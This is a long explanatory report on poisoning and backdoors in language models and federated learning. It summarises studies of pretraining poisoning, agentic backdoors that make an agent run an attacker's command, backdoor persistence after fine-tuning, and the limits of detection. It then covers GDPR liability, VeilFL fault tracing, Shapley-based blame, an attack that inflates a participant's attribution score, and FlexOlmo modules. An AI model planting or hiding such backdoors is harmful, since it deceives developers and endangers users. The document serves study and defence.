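where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and how long it trains. They did not measure backdoors. A few hundred documents in a trillion tokens could therefore leave general quality almost untouched and still teach the model what to do when it meets a rare trigger.

The trigger's rarity probably explains much of the difference. Clean documents don't contain it, so adding more of them does little to counteract the backdoor. Honest participants' data did counteract it in Sun and colleagues' digit experiment.

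The two studies also differ in their models and in the attacker's access. Shejwalkar and colleagues worked mostly with small image classifiers. The 250-document experiment used large language models, which can learn from fewer examples. Its poisoned documents also acted directly on the model throughout training, whereas averaging and caps limit a participant's influence in federated learning.

That experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if the twenty holders kept their text and sent updates instead. *FedGraph* (2026) describes backdoors in federated fine-tuning of language models as underexplored. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) argues that untrusted data spread among honest participants may be a practical threat in its own right. That situation resembles the one where the holders have a dozen bad documents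 each.

### Does later training remove the backdoor?

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues simulated this with models that had learned to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. After they trained the models to answer German questions in English, the backdoor almost disappeared from Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. This was a favourable test because the researchers knew which behaviour to train away, whereas a developer may not know that a backdoor exists.

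Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. Poison in the pretraining text planted a backdoor that made the agent run an attacker's command. When the poison made up 0.1% of that text and the trigger was an ordinary file path in the user's request, the backdoor survived all the later training. The largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, it did so on 10.5%.

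Much smaller amounts of poison had little effect. In a single training run with 2,500 short documents and the rare string, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the original experiment. This suggests that harmful behaviours need considerably more poison than gibberish does, at least if they are to survive later training.

The evidence on model size conflicts. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept the backdoor better, but Graf and colleagues found the reverse for a planted preference, such as favouring Boeing over Airbus. In Graf's largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, instruction tuning reduced the shift in preference from 19 percentage points to 2.6. A general preference may be easier to overwrite than a response to a specific trigger. Both teams pretrained smaller models than Souly and colleagues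 did, so neither study shows what happens above 13 billion parameters.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning greatly weakened backdoors in software-engineering agents, but that later reinforcement learning could preserve what remained and sometimes strengthened it. Developers therefore have good reason to expect later training to help, but not to rely on it.

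### What each party can check

A data holder knows best where its documents came from and when it copied them. Graf and colleagues suggest treating user comments separately from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of the same page from different dates. The holder can also search for odd strings that recur in unrelated documents, and keep provenance records with an exact copy of what it contributed. It is much easier to blame a holder for not knowing where its documents came from than for not reading 355,000 of them, which would be an unreasonable demand.

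These checks do nothing against a holder that poisons its own data on purpose. A coordinator that receives all twenty shares can search them together, which makes a string that occurs a dozen times in each share easier to notice. The coordinator can't do this if the text stays with the holders. The compute provider can't realistically find 250 poisoned documents among the files on its machines.

Only the developer can test the finished model before release, and the usual tests won't reveal the poisoning. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on general ability. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a backdoor scanner for models whose parameters are public. The method lets the model generate text freely, since it may reproduce poisoned training data it has memorised. When *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs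 via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried that idea on a backdoor linked to an obsession with fictional franchises, only one of 512 outputs was related to it.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and found no method that reliably exposed every backdoor. The most successful method tried about 24,000 candidate strings and ranked them by their effect, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, which a developer could not do. They planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on data in which 1% to 10% of the examples were poisoned, so their work tests detection and does not show whether the 250-document result holds for larger models.

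Because neither filtering nor testing is dependable, Hu and colleagues recommend controlling what an agent can do, for example by running it in an isolated environment and asking a person to confirm risky commands. This can limit the damage even if nobody finds the trigger. No data holder can take this precaution, because it depends on how the developer and its customers run the model.

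## Hospitals training a tumour model together: duties under data protection law

Hospitals can rarely pool their scans as language model developers pool text, so nobody outside a hospital can search its data for mistakes. The Federated Tumor Segmentation project trained a model under these conditions, and its organisers published an unusually full account of what went wrong. The model outlines glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans to help doctors plan surgery and radiotherapy. Only about 3 people in 100,000 develop the disease each year, so a single hospital sees too few patients to train a good model.

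### What the 71 sites did

*Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) reports using data from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents, more than any earlier federated learning study. Only some of the sites trained the model.

| Group | Sites | Patients | Part in the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sites | 49 | 5,493 | Trained on four fifths of their cases and tested on the rest |
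| Held-out sites | 6 | 590 | Tested the model on cases it had never met |
| Sources of a public dataset | 16 | 231 | Their published scans produced the starting model and stayed in the training |

The model therefore learned from 65 sites, and only 55 actively took part.

According to *OpenFL*, an article on the training software, the University of Pennsylvania led the project and ran the aggregation server. The organisers gave every site the same tools and an illustrated guide to labelling. Each site got approval from its ethics board, stripped identifying details from the files and removed the skull and face from the images, since software can reconstruct a face from a scan. Programs then drafted the tumour outlines, and specialists were to correct them by hand. The project used federated averaging, with each site training on its own cases once per round. The server ran inside sealed hardware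 that kept the updates confidential. Training stopped after 73 rounds, with no meaningful change since round 42.

The researchers measured success with the Dice score, which compares the region $A$ that the model marks with the region $B$ that the specialist marks:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

If the model marks 120 points, the specialist marks 100, and 88 of them coincide, the score is (2 × 88)/(120 + 100), or 0.8. A perfect match scores 1. On the training sites' reserved cases, the starting model scored 0.62 for the tumour core, the part that matters for surgery. The final model improved on that score by 33%, which would bring it to about 0.82. At the held-out sites, the improvement for the tumour core was 27%. For the whole tumour, it was 16% in both tests, although the paper's abstract gives 23%.

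More data stopped helping fairly early, as a preliminary model trained with 2,471 patients did about as well on held-out cases as the final one. A coordinator in this position can leave out a hospital whose labels look doubtful without making the model much worse, if it can identify that hospital.

### The wrong labels at Site 48

After every round, each site tested the shared model on cases it had set aside and reported the score. Large errors in a site's data lowered the overall score, so the organisers could find and correct them during training. Smaller errors went unnoticed until after training, when the researchers looked for sites with unusually low scores. Site 48 was one of these, and some of its tumour outlines were wrong.

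Site 48 had 46 patients, about 0.8% of the cases used in training, so federated averaging gave it a small weight. Pati and colleagues think this is why the site's errors did no visible harm to the shared model. They do not know how much better the model would have been without those errors.

The scores alone did not prove that the labels were wrong, because a low score can also mean that a hospital has unusual patients or an old scanner. Somebody has to look at the scans to tell the difference. The site shared a small sample, which contained similar errors. The organisers also gathered 332 of the held-out cases in one place for testing. The project kept nearly all its scans at their source, but its quality checks relied on sharing a few.

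The AEPD suggests further checks that leave the data where it is. A coordinator can ask each hospital for statistics about its cases, or test the shared model with and without one hospital's contribution to see whether it helps. These checks work best against careless mistakes. A dishonest hospital could invent its statistics and scores, and a backdoor would not change the scores unless the reserved scans happened to contain the trigger.

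### The double black box

In *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI*, Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025) argue that it may never be possible to trace harm from errors like these to a hospital. Doctors already cannot see why a neural network gives a particular answer. In federated learning, the developer and the aggregator cannot see the training data either, so they face two black boxes. Suppose a hospital contributes poor data, the model learns a false association from it, and doctors elsewhere give several patients the wrong treatment as a result. If nobody can work out which hospital was at fault, nobody can hold it responsible or deter others from the same carelessness. The developers might have to withdraw the model everywhere and redesign it.

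The tumour project shows that organisers can learn more about the training data than the idea of a second box suggests. They found a hospital with bad labels, and needed its scans only for the last step. Hatherley and colleagues also claim that studies of this kind cannot provide any information about their training data. That is too strong, because a coordinator can ask hospitals for a good deal of information about data it cannot see. Pati and colleagues published the patients' age range (7 to 94), the ratio of men to women, the makes of scanner and the number of cases from each site.

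The researchers found labelling errors by examining a site that already looked suspicious. An injured patient would have only one wrong tumour outline and would have to trace it back to the site that caused it. None of the project's checks links an outline to a site. Technical methods for tracing a bad contribution exist, but the project did not use them.

The problem at Site 48 was also easier to notice because the hospital was small. Each site scored the model against its own labels, so a small hospital with odd labels stood out. A large hospital with the same fault would have pulled the shared model towards its own mistakes, and its scores might then have looked good. Errors common to many sites would be even harder to notice. Most sites began from outlines drafted by similar software, and if the specialists had all missed the same mistake in those drafts, the model would still have agreed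 with their labels.

The averaging that diluted Site 48's errors would also dilute the contribution of a small hospital whose patients really are different. Hatherley and colleagues warn that the shared model may work less well for such patients.

The argument is therefore right about the injured patient's difficulty but overstates the coordinator's excuse. A coordinator can require scores from every site, ask for a sample when a score looks wrong, or pay an independent specialist to inspect labels on the hospital's premises. If it does none of these, its ignorance is partly its own choice.

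### Controllers and processors

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most duties on controllers, which decide why and how to process personal data, and some on processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf. Training on a patient's scan counts as processing even if the scan never leaves the hospital. According to Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), the hospital still needs a legal basis and must be open with patients, use no more data than necessary, and secure the data properly.

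Under Article 26 of the GDPR, parties that decide the purposes and means together are joint controllers. European hospitals in a project like this one would probably qualify, since each agrees to a common aim and method. A university that designs the study, chooses the model and writes the labelling rules would probably qualify too, even if it never sees a scan. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that a Jehovah's Witnesses community could be a joint controller of notes its members took while preaching door to door, even if it had no access to them.

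In 2019 the same court held that a party is a joint controller only for the operations whose purposes and means it helps to decide. The case concerned a shop that had put a Facebook "Like" button on its website. On that reasoning, a hospital would share responsibility for the joint training, but not for how another hospital had collected its scans years earlier.

A site is a processor, governed by Article 28, only if it works on another body's instructions and for that body's purposes. The American College of Radiology, one of the tumour project's held-out sites, comes close to this. It looked after scans from a clinical trial on behalf of a cancer research group, and the group made them available. A hospital that trains on its own patients' scans, for research it chose to join, would find it hard to claim that it is a processor.

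Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues (2025), in *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics*, class the data holders as controllers and the servers and computing facilities as processors. That classification fits a university that only hosts a server, but not one that runs the study. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor that itself decides the purposes and means of processing is treated as a controller, whatever the contract calls it.

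| Party | Likely role | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital training on its own patients' scans | Joint controller | Acting only on another body's instructions makes it a processor |
| University that designs the study and runs the server | Joint controller | Only hosting the server, as instructed, makes it a processor |
| Cloud company that rents out the server | Processor, if the updates are personal data | Using the updates for its own purposes makes it a controller |
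| Software supplier that never handles the data | Neither | Access to patient data for technical support makes it a processor |

Joint controllers must agree who does what, especially who informs patients and who answers their requests. The arrangement has to match the controllers' real roles, and patients are entitled to know its main points.

A contract with a processor must set out the purpose and duration of the work and the kinds of data involved. It must also require the processor to follow documented instructions, keep the data secure and confidential, and obtain permission before using subcontractors. The processor must delete or return the data at the end, allow audits, and help the controller deal with patients' requests and security breaches.

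### Claiming the whole loss from one hospital

Article 82 gives a right to compensation to anyone who suffers damage because of a breach of the GDPR. It makes controllers and processors jointly and severally liable if they took part in the same processing and bear some responsibility for the damage.

Suppose that, in the three-hospital stroke project, thieves steal the updates from the university's badly protected server, reconstruct part of a Spanish patient's record and publish it, causing the patient a loss of €20,000. The Spanish hospital is partly responsible because it sent its updates unmasked without assessing the risk. The patient can sue the hospital in Spain for the full €20,000. If the university bears three quarters of the responsibility, the hospital can then recover €15,000 from it. A controller that the patient sues can avoid liability only by proving that it was in no way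 responsible for the event. A processor, by contrast, is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or went against the controller's lawful instructions.

This partly solves the problem of two black boxes. The patient still has to prove a breach, a loss and a link between them, but does not have to work out how much each party contributed. The parties, who know far more about the project, can dispute their shares among themselves afterwards.

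Article 82 is much less useful to a patient injured because a surgeon relied on a wrong tumour outline. It covers damage from unlawful processing of personal data, and a hospital can label scans badly without breaking the GDPR. The regulation contains a principle of accuracy, but the AEPD warns against confusing it with the quality of training data, which depends on whether the resulting model performs well enough. The patient's own scans may never have been used in training. Such a claim would more naturally rest on medical negligence or product liability.

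### When an update is personal data

Updates fall under the GDPR only if they are personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable person. In their joint paper, AEPD and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, suggest checking whether anyone could extract information about an individual in the training data from what the parties exchange. They consider this difficult in most cases and possible for only a fraction of the data, but they want the controller to assess it case by case when designing the system. The assessment should cover the updates as well as the finished model. The paper is not the Supervisor's official policy.

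The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepts a finished model as anonymous only if two risks are both insignificant (EDPB 2024, Opinion 28/2024). One is that somebody extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model. The other is that answers to queries reveal such data, whether or not anyone intended it. When assessing these risks, regulators have to consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

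Querying the tumour model would probably reveal little about the patients whose scans trained it, since it only draws outlines on the scans it receives. Direct extraction is harder to rule out because the organisers published the model, so anyone can study its parameters for as long as they like. Pati and colleagues list extraction among the remaining threats and call for more research on privacy.

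An update from a small hospital carries more privacy risk than the finished model. Site 48 trained on about 37 patients, and Hatherley and colleagues note that it is easier to discover whether a particular person was in the training data when the dataset is small. Malpetti and colleagues are less worried, because many published attacks require unrealistic access to the system. They argue that with simple models and enough patients, the parties may exchange little more than the summary statistics that journals already publish. They still advise a consortium to sign an agreement that permits the sharing of personal data, in case updates turn out to contain some. This is sensible, since an unnecessary clause does far less harm than an unlawful transfer of health records.

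The same update might be personal data for the hospital, which has the scans, but anonymous for the university, which doesn't. The Court of Justice considered a similar situation in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025 (CJEU, *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data*, 2025). An EU agency had collected comments from the former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank, replaced the names with codes, and passed the comments to a consultancy. According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), coded data is not always personal data from the recipient's point of view, but duties to inform people apply when the data is collected. Chiara (2025), in *Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law*, reads the judgment as confirming that whether data is personal depends on who holds it.

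The case was not about machine learning, but its reasoning suggests that sealed hardware or secure aggregation could keep the university's handling of the updates outside the GDPR. The hospital would gain much less because it still processes the original scans, and it should tell patients about the university's part in the project even if the university cannot identify anyone.

The law may change again. In its Digital Omnibus package, the European Commission proposed writing a version of this approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the existing definition and add standards for coded data instead. The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so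 consortia should plan around the court's ruling for now.

### Sending updates across borders

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). The sender normally needs either an official EU decision that the destination protects data adequately or a safeguard such as standard contract clauses. If updates are personal data, a European hospital in the tumour project made a new transfer to Pennsylvania in every round it joined. If the shared model is also personal data, the server then sent personal data on to sites on several other continents.

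For projects between the EU and the United States, Malpetti and colleagues recommend the transatlantic data framework or additional safeguards. The framework admits only organisations under the authority of certain US federal agencies. This generally excludes non-profit universities, so transfers to a server at one would usually need the contract clauses. The Canadian hospital in the stroke project would have a similar problem, because the EU's decision on Canada covers commercial organisations, and a public hospital is not normally one.

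The UK has its own version of the GDPR. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recommended in 2023 guidance that organisations combine federated learning with other protections, because model updates can reveal information about the training data. Under the regulator's anonymisation guidance, the same information can be personal data for one organisation and not for another, so British and EU hospitals can at least start from similar assumptions.

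Organising joint training is hard even between neighbouring countries under the same regulation. *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* (Peltonen and Chomutare, 2026) describes a federation of nine institutions in Finland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Estonia that ran from 2022 to 2025. It aimed to train language models on patient records to detect medical implants and harmful reactions to drugs. Configuring firewalls took weeks, and agreeing on a common model and a code of conduct took months. Peltonen and Chomutare complain that countries interpret the GDPR differently and that Europe has no legal framework for health data networks of this kind. They regard joint controllership as a fragile compromise that will hold "only until tested". Their article is a commentary and reports no results from the models, so it is better evidence about the work of organising a federation than about its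 medical value.

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that came into force in 2025, may eventually replace some of these private arrangements. Most of its rules on reusing health data for research are due to apply from March 2029. A public body will grant permits, and researchers will work on the data inside a secure computing environment from which they may take only non-personal results. The regulation also specifies who is the controller at each stage, which would reduce disputes between the parties. But a trained model could leave the environment only if it contained no personal data, so the project could release its model only if it passed the EDPB's test. Peltonen and Chomutare expect the regulation to bring more legal clarity but fear that it will strengthen the central data stores it was meant to break up.

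### What a consortium agreement can and cannot do

A good agreement can divide up most of the practical work. It can name one contact for patients and specify whether the consortium shares a data protection officer, the person who advises on compliance. *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, a review of the field, recommends keeping training logs and settling who may start a training run, who approves updates and who responds to faults. After Site 48, it would also be wise to require every hospital to report its scores, to supply a sample or admit an inspector when a score looks wrong, and to accept suspension until it has corrected its labels.

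The agreement should also say who owns the model, because this is easier to settle before the model is worth anything. Malpetti and colleagues think the members should share any profits because they control the consortium jointly. Peltonen and Chomutare doubt that simple formulas will satisfy the universities' lawyers, and they consider ownership unresolved.

The parties can also agree how to divide the cost of a claim among themselves, but their agreement does not bind patients or regulators. Under Article 26, patients can exercise their rights against any of the joint controllers, whatever the agreement says, and the agreement does not limit claims under Article 82. Regulators can investigate and fine a hospital for its own breaches even if another member promised to handle compliance.

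A promise of reimbursement is only as reliable as the member that makes it. A hospital that contributes data from 46 patients and makes one careless mistake could have to pay an entire claim, then pursue a university on another continent for the amount beyond its own share. It would be wise to ask about insurance before connecting to the server.

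## Tracing or withdrawing one party's contribution: VeilFL, data attribution and FlexOlmo

A hospital that has paid a whole claim can try to recover part of the money from the consortium member at fault, but it must first show which member that was. Secure aggregation makes this very hard, because it protects patients' records by hiding each member's updates to the model, including any that damaged it.

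*Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), a review that started from about 120 works, finds that every family of defences faces this conflict. The more privacy a method provides, the less an investigator can usually see. Signed logs and similar tools improve the evidence but don't stop an attack, and the extra work is more practical for a few hospitals than for millions of phones. The review classifies attacks by how much of the training anyone can observe, how precisely an investigator can assign blame (to a record, a participant, a round or only the whole project), what evidence this takes, and whom everyone has to trust. It also warns that a dishonest aggregator could send different versions of the model to different participants and plant a backdoor in only some versions, which a participant who sees only one copy would not notice.

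Researchers have tried to ease the conflict in several ways. VeilFL keeps participants anonymous until they have broken the rules several times. Data attribution estimates how much each holder contributed to the result. FlexOlmo keeps each holder's contribution in its own part of the model, so the developer can leave it out later.

### VeilFL: a name only after repeated faults

In *VeilFL*, Mishra, Abidin and Preneel (2026) consider a consortium whose members want to hide which training rounds they join. A hospital that joins a round on a rare disease, for example, reveals that it has such patients. Giving each member a permanent number would let anyone follow it from round to round, but with no number at all, the consortium couldn't tell one member that broke the rules five times from five members that each made one mistake. *VeilFL* therefore links a member's faults to one another first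 and identifies the member later.

A member first registers with an issuer, which checks the member's identity and gives it an anonymous credential. The member can prove that the credential is valid without revealing its name. The credential is tied to a secret number that only the member knows. The issuer keeps a private directory with each member's name and a value computed from that member's secret number.

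In each round, the member splits its update into two parts and sends one to each of two aggregators. For example, if the update is (3, 4) and arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, the member might send the random numbers (710, 128) to one aggregator and (293, 876) to the other. Each part looks random on its own, but the two parts add up to (3, 4). Each aggregator adds up the parts it has received from all members, and the two aggregators combine only their totals.

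Before adding anything, the aggregators jointly run PINE, an existing method for checking the size of an update that neither of them can read. An update $x$ with $d$ numbers passes if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2 \le \mathcal{B}$$

With a bound $\mathcal{B}$ of 25, which corresponds to the cap of 5 in the keyboard example, (3, 4) just passes and (30, 40) fails. Malware can't skip this check, although it might skip the cap on Gboard's phones. However, the project needs a second, independent aggregator.

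VeilFL recognises two faults: an update that fails the size check, and two different submissions by the same member in one round. A tracing committee can then open the faulty submission. If an agreed number of faults come from the same member, a separate identification committee can make it possible to identify that member.

| Stage | What it reveals | Who learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary submission | Proof of membership and a pseudonym that changes every round | The two aggregators |
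| Confirmed fault | The faulty submission's public part, under that round's pseudonym | Anyone who reads the public log |
| First opening | A lasting handle that links this member's faults | Anyone who reads the public log |
| Second opening | The member's directory entry | The issuer, which can look up the name |

An example with small numbers shows how the handle can link faults without revealing the member's name. In this example, each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23, the member's secret is 5, and the identification committee's secret is 3.

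- **Registration:** The committee publishes 2³ = 8. The member raises this to its own secret, 8⁵, which wraps around to 16. The issuer writes 16 beside the member's name.
- **Ordinary rounds:** Each round has a new base number. With base 3 the member's pseudonym is 3⁵, or 13, and with base 4 it is 4⁵, or 12. A second submission in the first round would show 13 again, but an outsider can't connect 13 with 12.
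- **First opening:** The tracing committee reveals 2⁵, or 9. This handle comes up at every fault by the same member, but it isn't in the issuer's directory.
- **Second opening:** The identification committee raises 9 to its secret, 9³, and gets 16, which is in the directory.

Anyone could work out these secrets by trial and error because the example numbers are small. The numbers used in practice are far too large for that. Each committee also divides its key among its members, so several must cooperate to use it.

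On one computer, creating a submission took 2.11 milliseconds and checking one took 3.01 milliseconds. VeilFL added 1,248 bytes to each submission, and each opening took less than 4.3 milliseconds, even when it needed five members of a nine-member committee. These figures are low partly because they leave out PINE itself, the network and the training. The test also used updates of only 1,000 numbers, whereas Gboard's models have millions.

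### A fault is not the same as harm

Mishra and colleagues exclude harmful updates that stay within the size bound. An attacker who plants a backdoor through small updates over many rounds commits no fault, so an honest committee never opens the attacker's submissions. In the stroke project, where the damage was discovered a year after release, the log might well have been empty.

Investigating an old submission would be difficult. Every submission carries the handle in encrypted form, so a tracing committee willing to break its own rules could open an old one, but it would learn only the handle. Naming the member would also take the identification committee and the issuer, and none of the three could see what the member had sent. Recovering the update would require the two aggregators to have kept their parts of it and to combine them, which they promise never to do. A consortium should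 decide in advance whether to keep those parts for a court, because the choice affects both the evidence and the privacy of every member.

Members have to trust the two aggregators not to collude. Together, the aggregators could read every update. They could also falsely accuse a member of failing the size check, because outsiders can't repeat the check and have only the aggregators' two signatures as evidence of the result. The accused member could clear its name by publishing both parts of its update, which anyone could check against the digital fingerprints in the public record, but the update would then no longer be private. The evidence for duplicate submissions is stronger, because anyone can compare their public parts.

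The issuer has to be reliable too, since a member that registered three times could act as three members. Network addresses can reveal who is taking part, unless the members use an anonymising network. If three hospitals all join every round, there is no participation to hide, so VeilFL makes more sense for a federation of hundreds of clinics than for the stroke project.

### Scoring each holder's contribution

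Data attribution estimates how much each record or data holder influenced what a model does. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) describes how a hospital consortium could use attribution scores to divide payments, and how a marketplace could expel suppliers that score too low. The scores might also help to assign blame.

The simplest method, leave-one-out, compares the full model with one trained without a particular holder. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, instead imagines the holders joining one at a time. It averages what a holder adds over every possible order:

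$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \Big[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \Big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of holders, $\pi$ is one order in which the holders join, $P_i^{\pi}$ is the group that joined before holder $i$, and $v$ is the score of a model trained by a given group.

Suppose the stroke model is 50% accurate without any hospital's data. Hospitals A and B have similar patients, and data from either one alone raises accuracy to 70%. Data from C alone raises it to 58%. Accuracy is 74% with data from A and B, 78% with data from C and either A or B, and 82% with data from all three.

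| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 4 | 8 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 4 | 8 |
| B, A, C | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 4 | 8 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **12** | **12** | **8** |

The Shapley values add up to the full gain of 32 points. Leave-one-out gives C 8 points but A and B only 4 each, because A and B can nearly replace each other. C is thus the most valuable hospital under leave-one-out and the least valuable under Shapley, although both methods use the same models. Any contract that relies on attribution should therefore name the method.

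To assign blame, the score has to measure the harmful behaviour instead of general accuracy. Suppose that B and C each supplied enough poisoned scans to plant the backdoor alone. Leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, since the backdoor survives without either of them. The twenty data holders who each passed on a dozen bad documents had the same excuse. The Shapley value does assign blame, giving B and C half each, because whichever joins first plants the backdoor and each joins first in half of the possible orders. Courts may or may not accept that division.

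Measuring this requires already knowing the trigger, and the full calculation soon becomes impossible because it covers every possible group of participants. Three hospitals form 8 groups, counting the empty one, and ten form 1,024. The 49 training sites in the tumour project would form about 563 trillion. The Federated Shapley Value method avoids retraining by testing, in each round, how much the participants' updates improve the current model. But the aggregator then needs to work with individual updates, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent.

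### How a participant can raise its own score

Gao and colleagues tested whether one participant could inflate its score without damaging the model. They simulated ten participants, each with about 3,000 pictures from only some of the categories, and usually made the lowest-scoring one the attacker. The attacker generated a few artificial pictures in categories it lacked, adjusted them so that they pushed the model by a normal amount in the direction it was already moving, and trained on them together with its real pictures.

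The attacker reached its highest rank in a test on CIFAR-10, the image dataset used in the comparison of aggregation rules. It climbed from tenth place to second, and its share of the total credit rose from 5.5% to 16.8%. Across nine combinations of dataset and model, it finished between second and seventh. Gao and colleagues describe this as a move into the upper half of the ranking, but the attacker reached the upper half in only three of the nine. The starting share of 5.5% is also odd, because the scaling they describe should give the lowest participant zero.

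The model's accuracy usually changed little, though it fell by 4.4 points in one case and rose by 7.1 in another. A standard filter for unusual updates caught the attacker less often than random guessing. Leave-one-out scores also shifted in the attacker's favour. Participants that already ranked high gained little from the attack.

The manipulation also changed the scores of honest participants, and the researchers warn that such systems may "misidentify harmful actors". They did not test this directly. Their attacker wanted credit, and nobody tried to plant a backdoor and shift the blame. The experiment was also small, with at most 15 participants, and used only image data. Even so, an accused hospital could use the results to challenge a score that an opponent presents as proof.

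Even an honestly calculated contribution score can mislead in a dispute about poisoning. If it measures accuracy on ordinary scans, a hospital that contributes many good scans and one backdoor will score highly. I expect a court would give more weight to a direct test, in which the stroke model is retrained three times, leaving out a different hospital each time, to see whose removal stops the marked scans from triggering the backdoor. This is practical with three hospitals, but each must train again on the same data as before. Because a guilty hospital would have every reason to clean its data first, the consortium would need fingerprints of the original files to check that nothing had changed.

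### FlexOlmo: a separate module for each data owner

Federated averaging blends everyone's contributions into the same model parameters, so one party's contribution is hard to remove later. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a language model developed at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle. The model avoids this blending by having a separate module for each data owner. Each owner trains its module on its own computers and hands over the module instead of the data.

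The model is a mixture of experts. Each layer of an ordinary language model contains a feedforward network, a large block of numbers that processes one token at a time. In a mixture of experts, several such blocks, known as experts, stand side by side. A small router decides which of them handle each token and how much weight each one gets. For an input $x$, the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{Top-}k} \text{softmax}(r(x))_i \, M_i(x)$$

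where $M_i$ is an expert and $r(x)$ is the router's list of scores. Only the $k$ experts with the highest scores take part, and the softmax function turns their scores into weights that add up to 1. If the public expert scores 2, the news expert 1 and the maths expert 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the developer deletes the news expert, the other two get 88% and 12%, and the model keeps working without any new training.

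The difficulty is to make experts work together when their owners trained them apart. FlexOlmo's procedure is as follows.

1. The coordinator trains a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public text.
2. Each data owner takes a copy and places a second expert beside the public one in every layer, starting from the same numbers.
3. The owner trains only this second expert and its own row of the router, on 50 billion tokens of its own text. Everything else stays frozen.
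4. The coordinator collects the experts and stacks the router's rows. It can then adjust the router using public text that resembles the owners' data.

Each expert is trained alongside the same frozen expert, so the experts also work fairly well together. The finished model has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for any token. It has eight experts, one public and seven from separate data owners. The researchers played all the owners themselves, using collections of news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit posts.

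| Model | Average over all tasks | Maths | Code | News writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model only | 42.4 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 |
| Best earlier merging method | 47.6 | 23.1 | 24.0 | 73.6 |
| FlexOlmo | 52.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 |

Shi and colleagues report an average improvement of 41% over the public model, but the average scores in the table rise by only about 24%. Keeping the data apart also lowers performance. In a smaller test with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while a model trained on all the same data together averaged 51.5, though it used about twice as much computing.

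When the researchers removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and stayed about the same at most other things. How much a withdrawal harms the model probably depends on whether another owner has similar material. On its own, the maths expert scored 15.8 on code, so the model might still do reasonably well on code without the code expert. No expert except the maths expert scored above 13.6 on maths. An owner with data that nobody else has could therefore bargain for better terms by threatening to withdraw it.

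*FlexMoRE* (2026), a later variant for federated training, lets owners contribute smaller modules alongside a full-size public one, which would help a hospital that can't afford to train billions of parameters.

FlexOlmo's design also makes tracing much easier. A developer that discovers a backdoor can switch off one module at a time to see when the behaviour disappears, a leave-one-out test that needs no retraining. Each module has a known owner, and the coordinator can keep an exact copy as evidence. The researchers did not test poisoned modules, which might be more dangerous than poisoned updates because averaging does not dilute them. Each owner also trains its own row of the router, so a dishonest owner might get its module chosen more often than it should be.

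### What removing a module leaves behind

According to Shi and colleagues, removing a module guarantees the complete removal of its data. The design ensures this as long as the shared layers stay frozen and no other owner has seen the data. The optional router adjustment weakens the guarantee slightly, because each owner's data helps select the public text used to adjust the router's rows for all the experts. A project that needs a strict guarantee would need to skip the adjustment or repeat it after a withdrawal. The average score was 52.4 with the adjustment and 51.3 without it.

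The guarantee becomes harder to keep when owners want to teach a model new behaviour as well as new knowledge. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues extended the method to the later stages of training in *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026). With the shared layers frozen, an expert trained to use software tools scored 20.3, barely above the 19.6 of a model without that training. After they unfroze the layers that handle the vocabulary, it scored 46.4. For reinforcement learning, they unfroze all the shared layers and then averaged the experts' versions of them.

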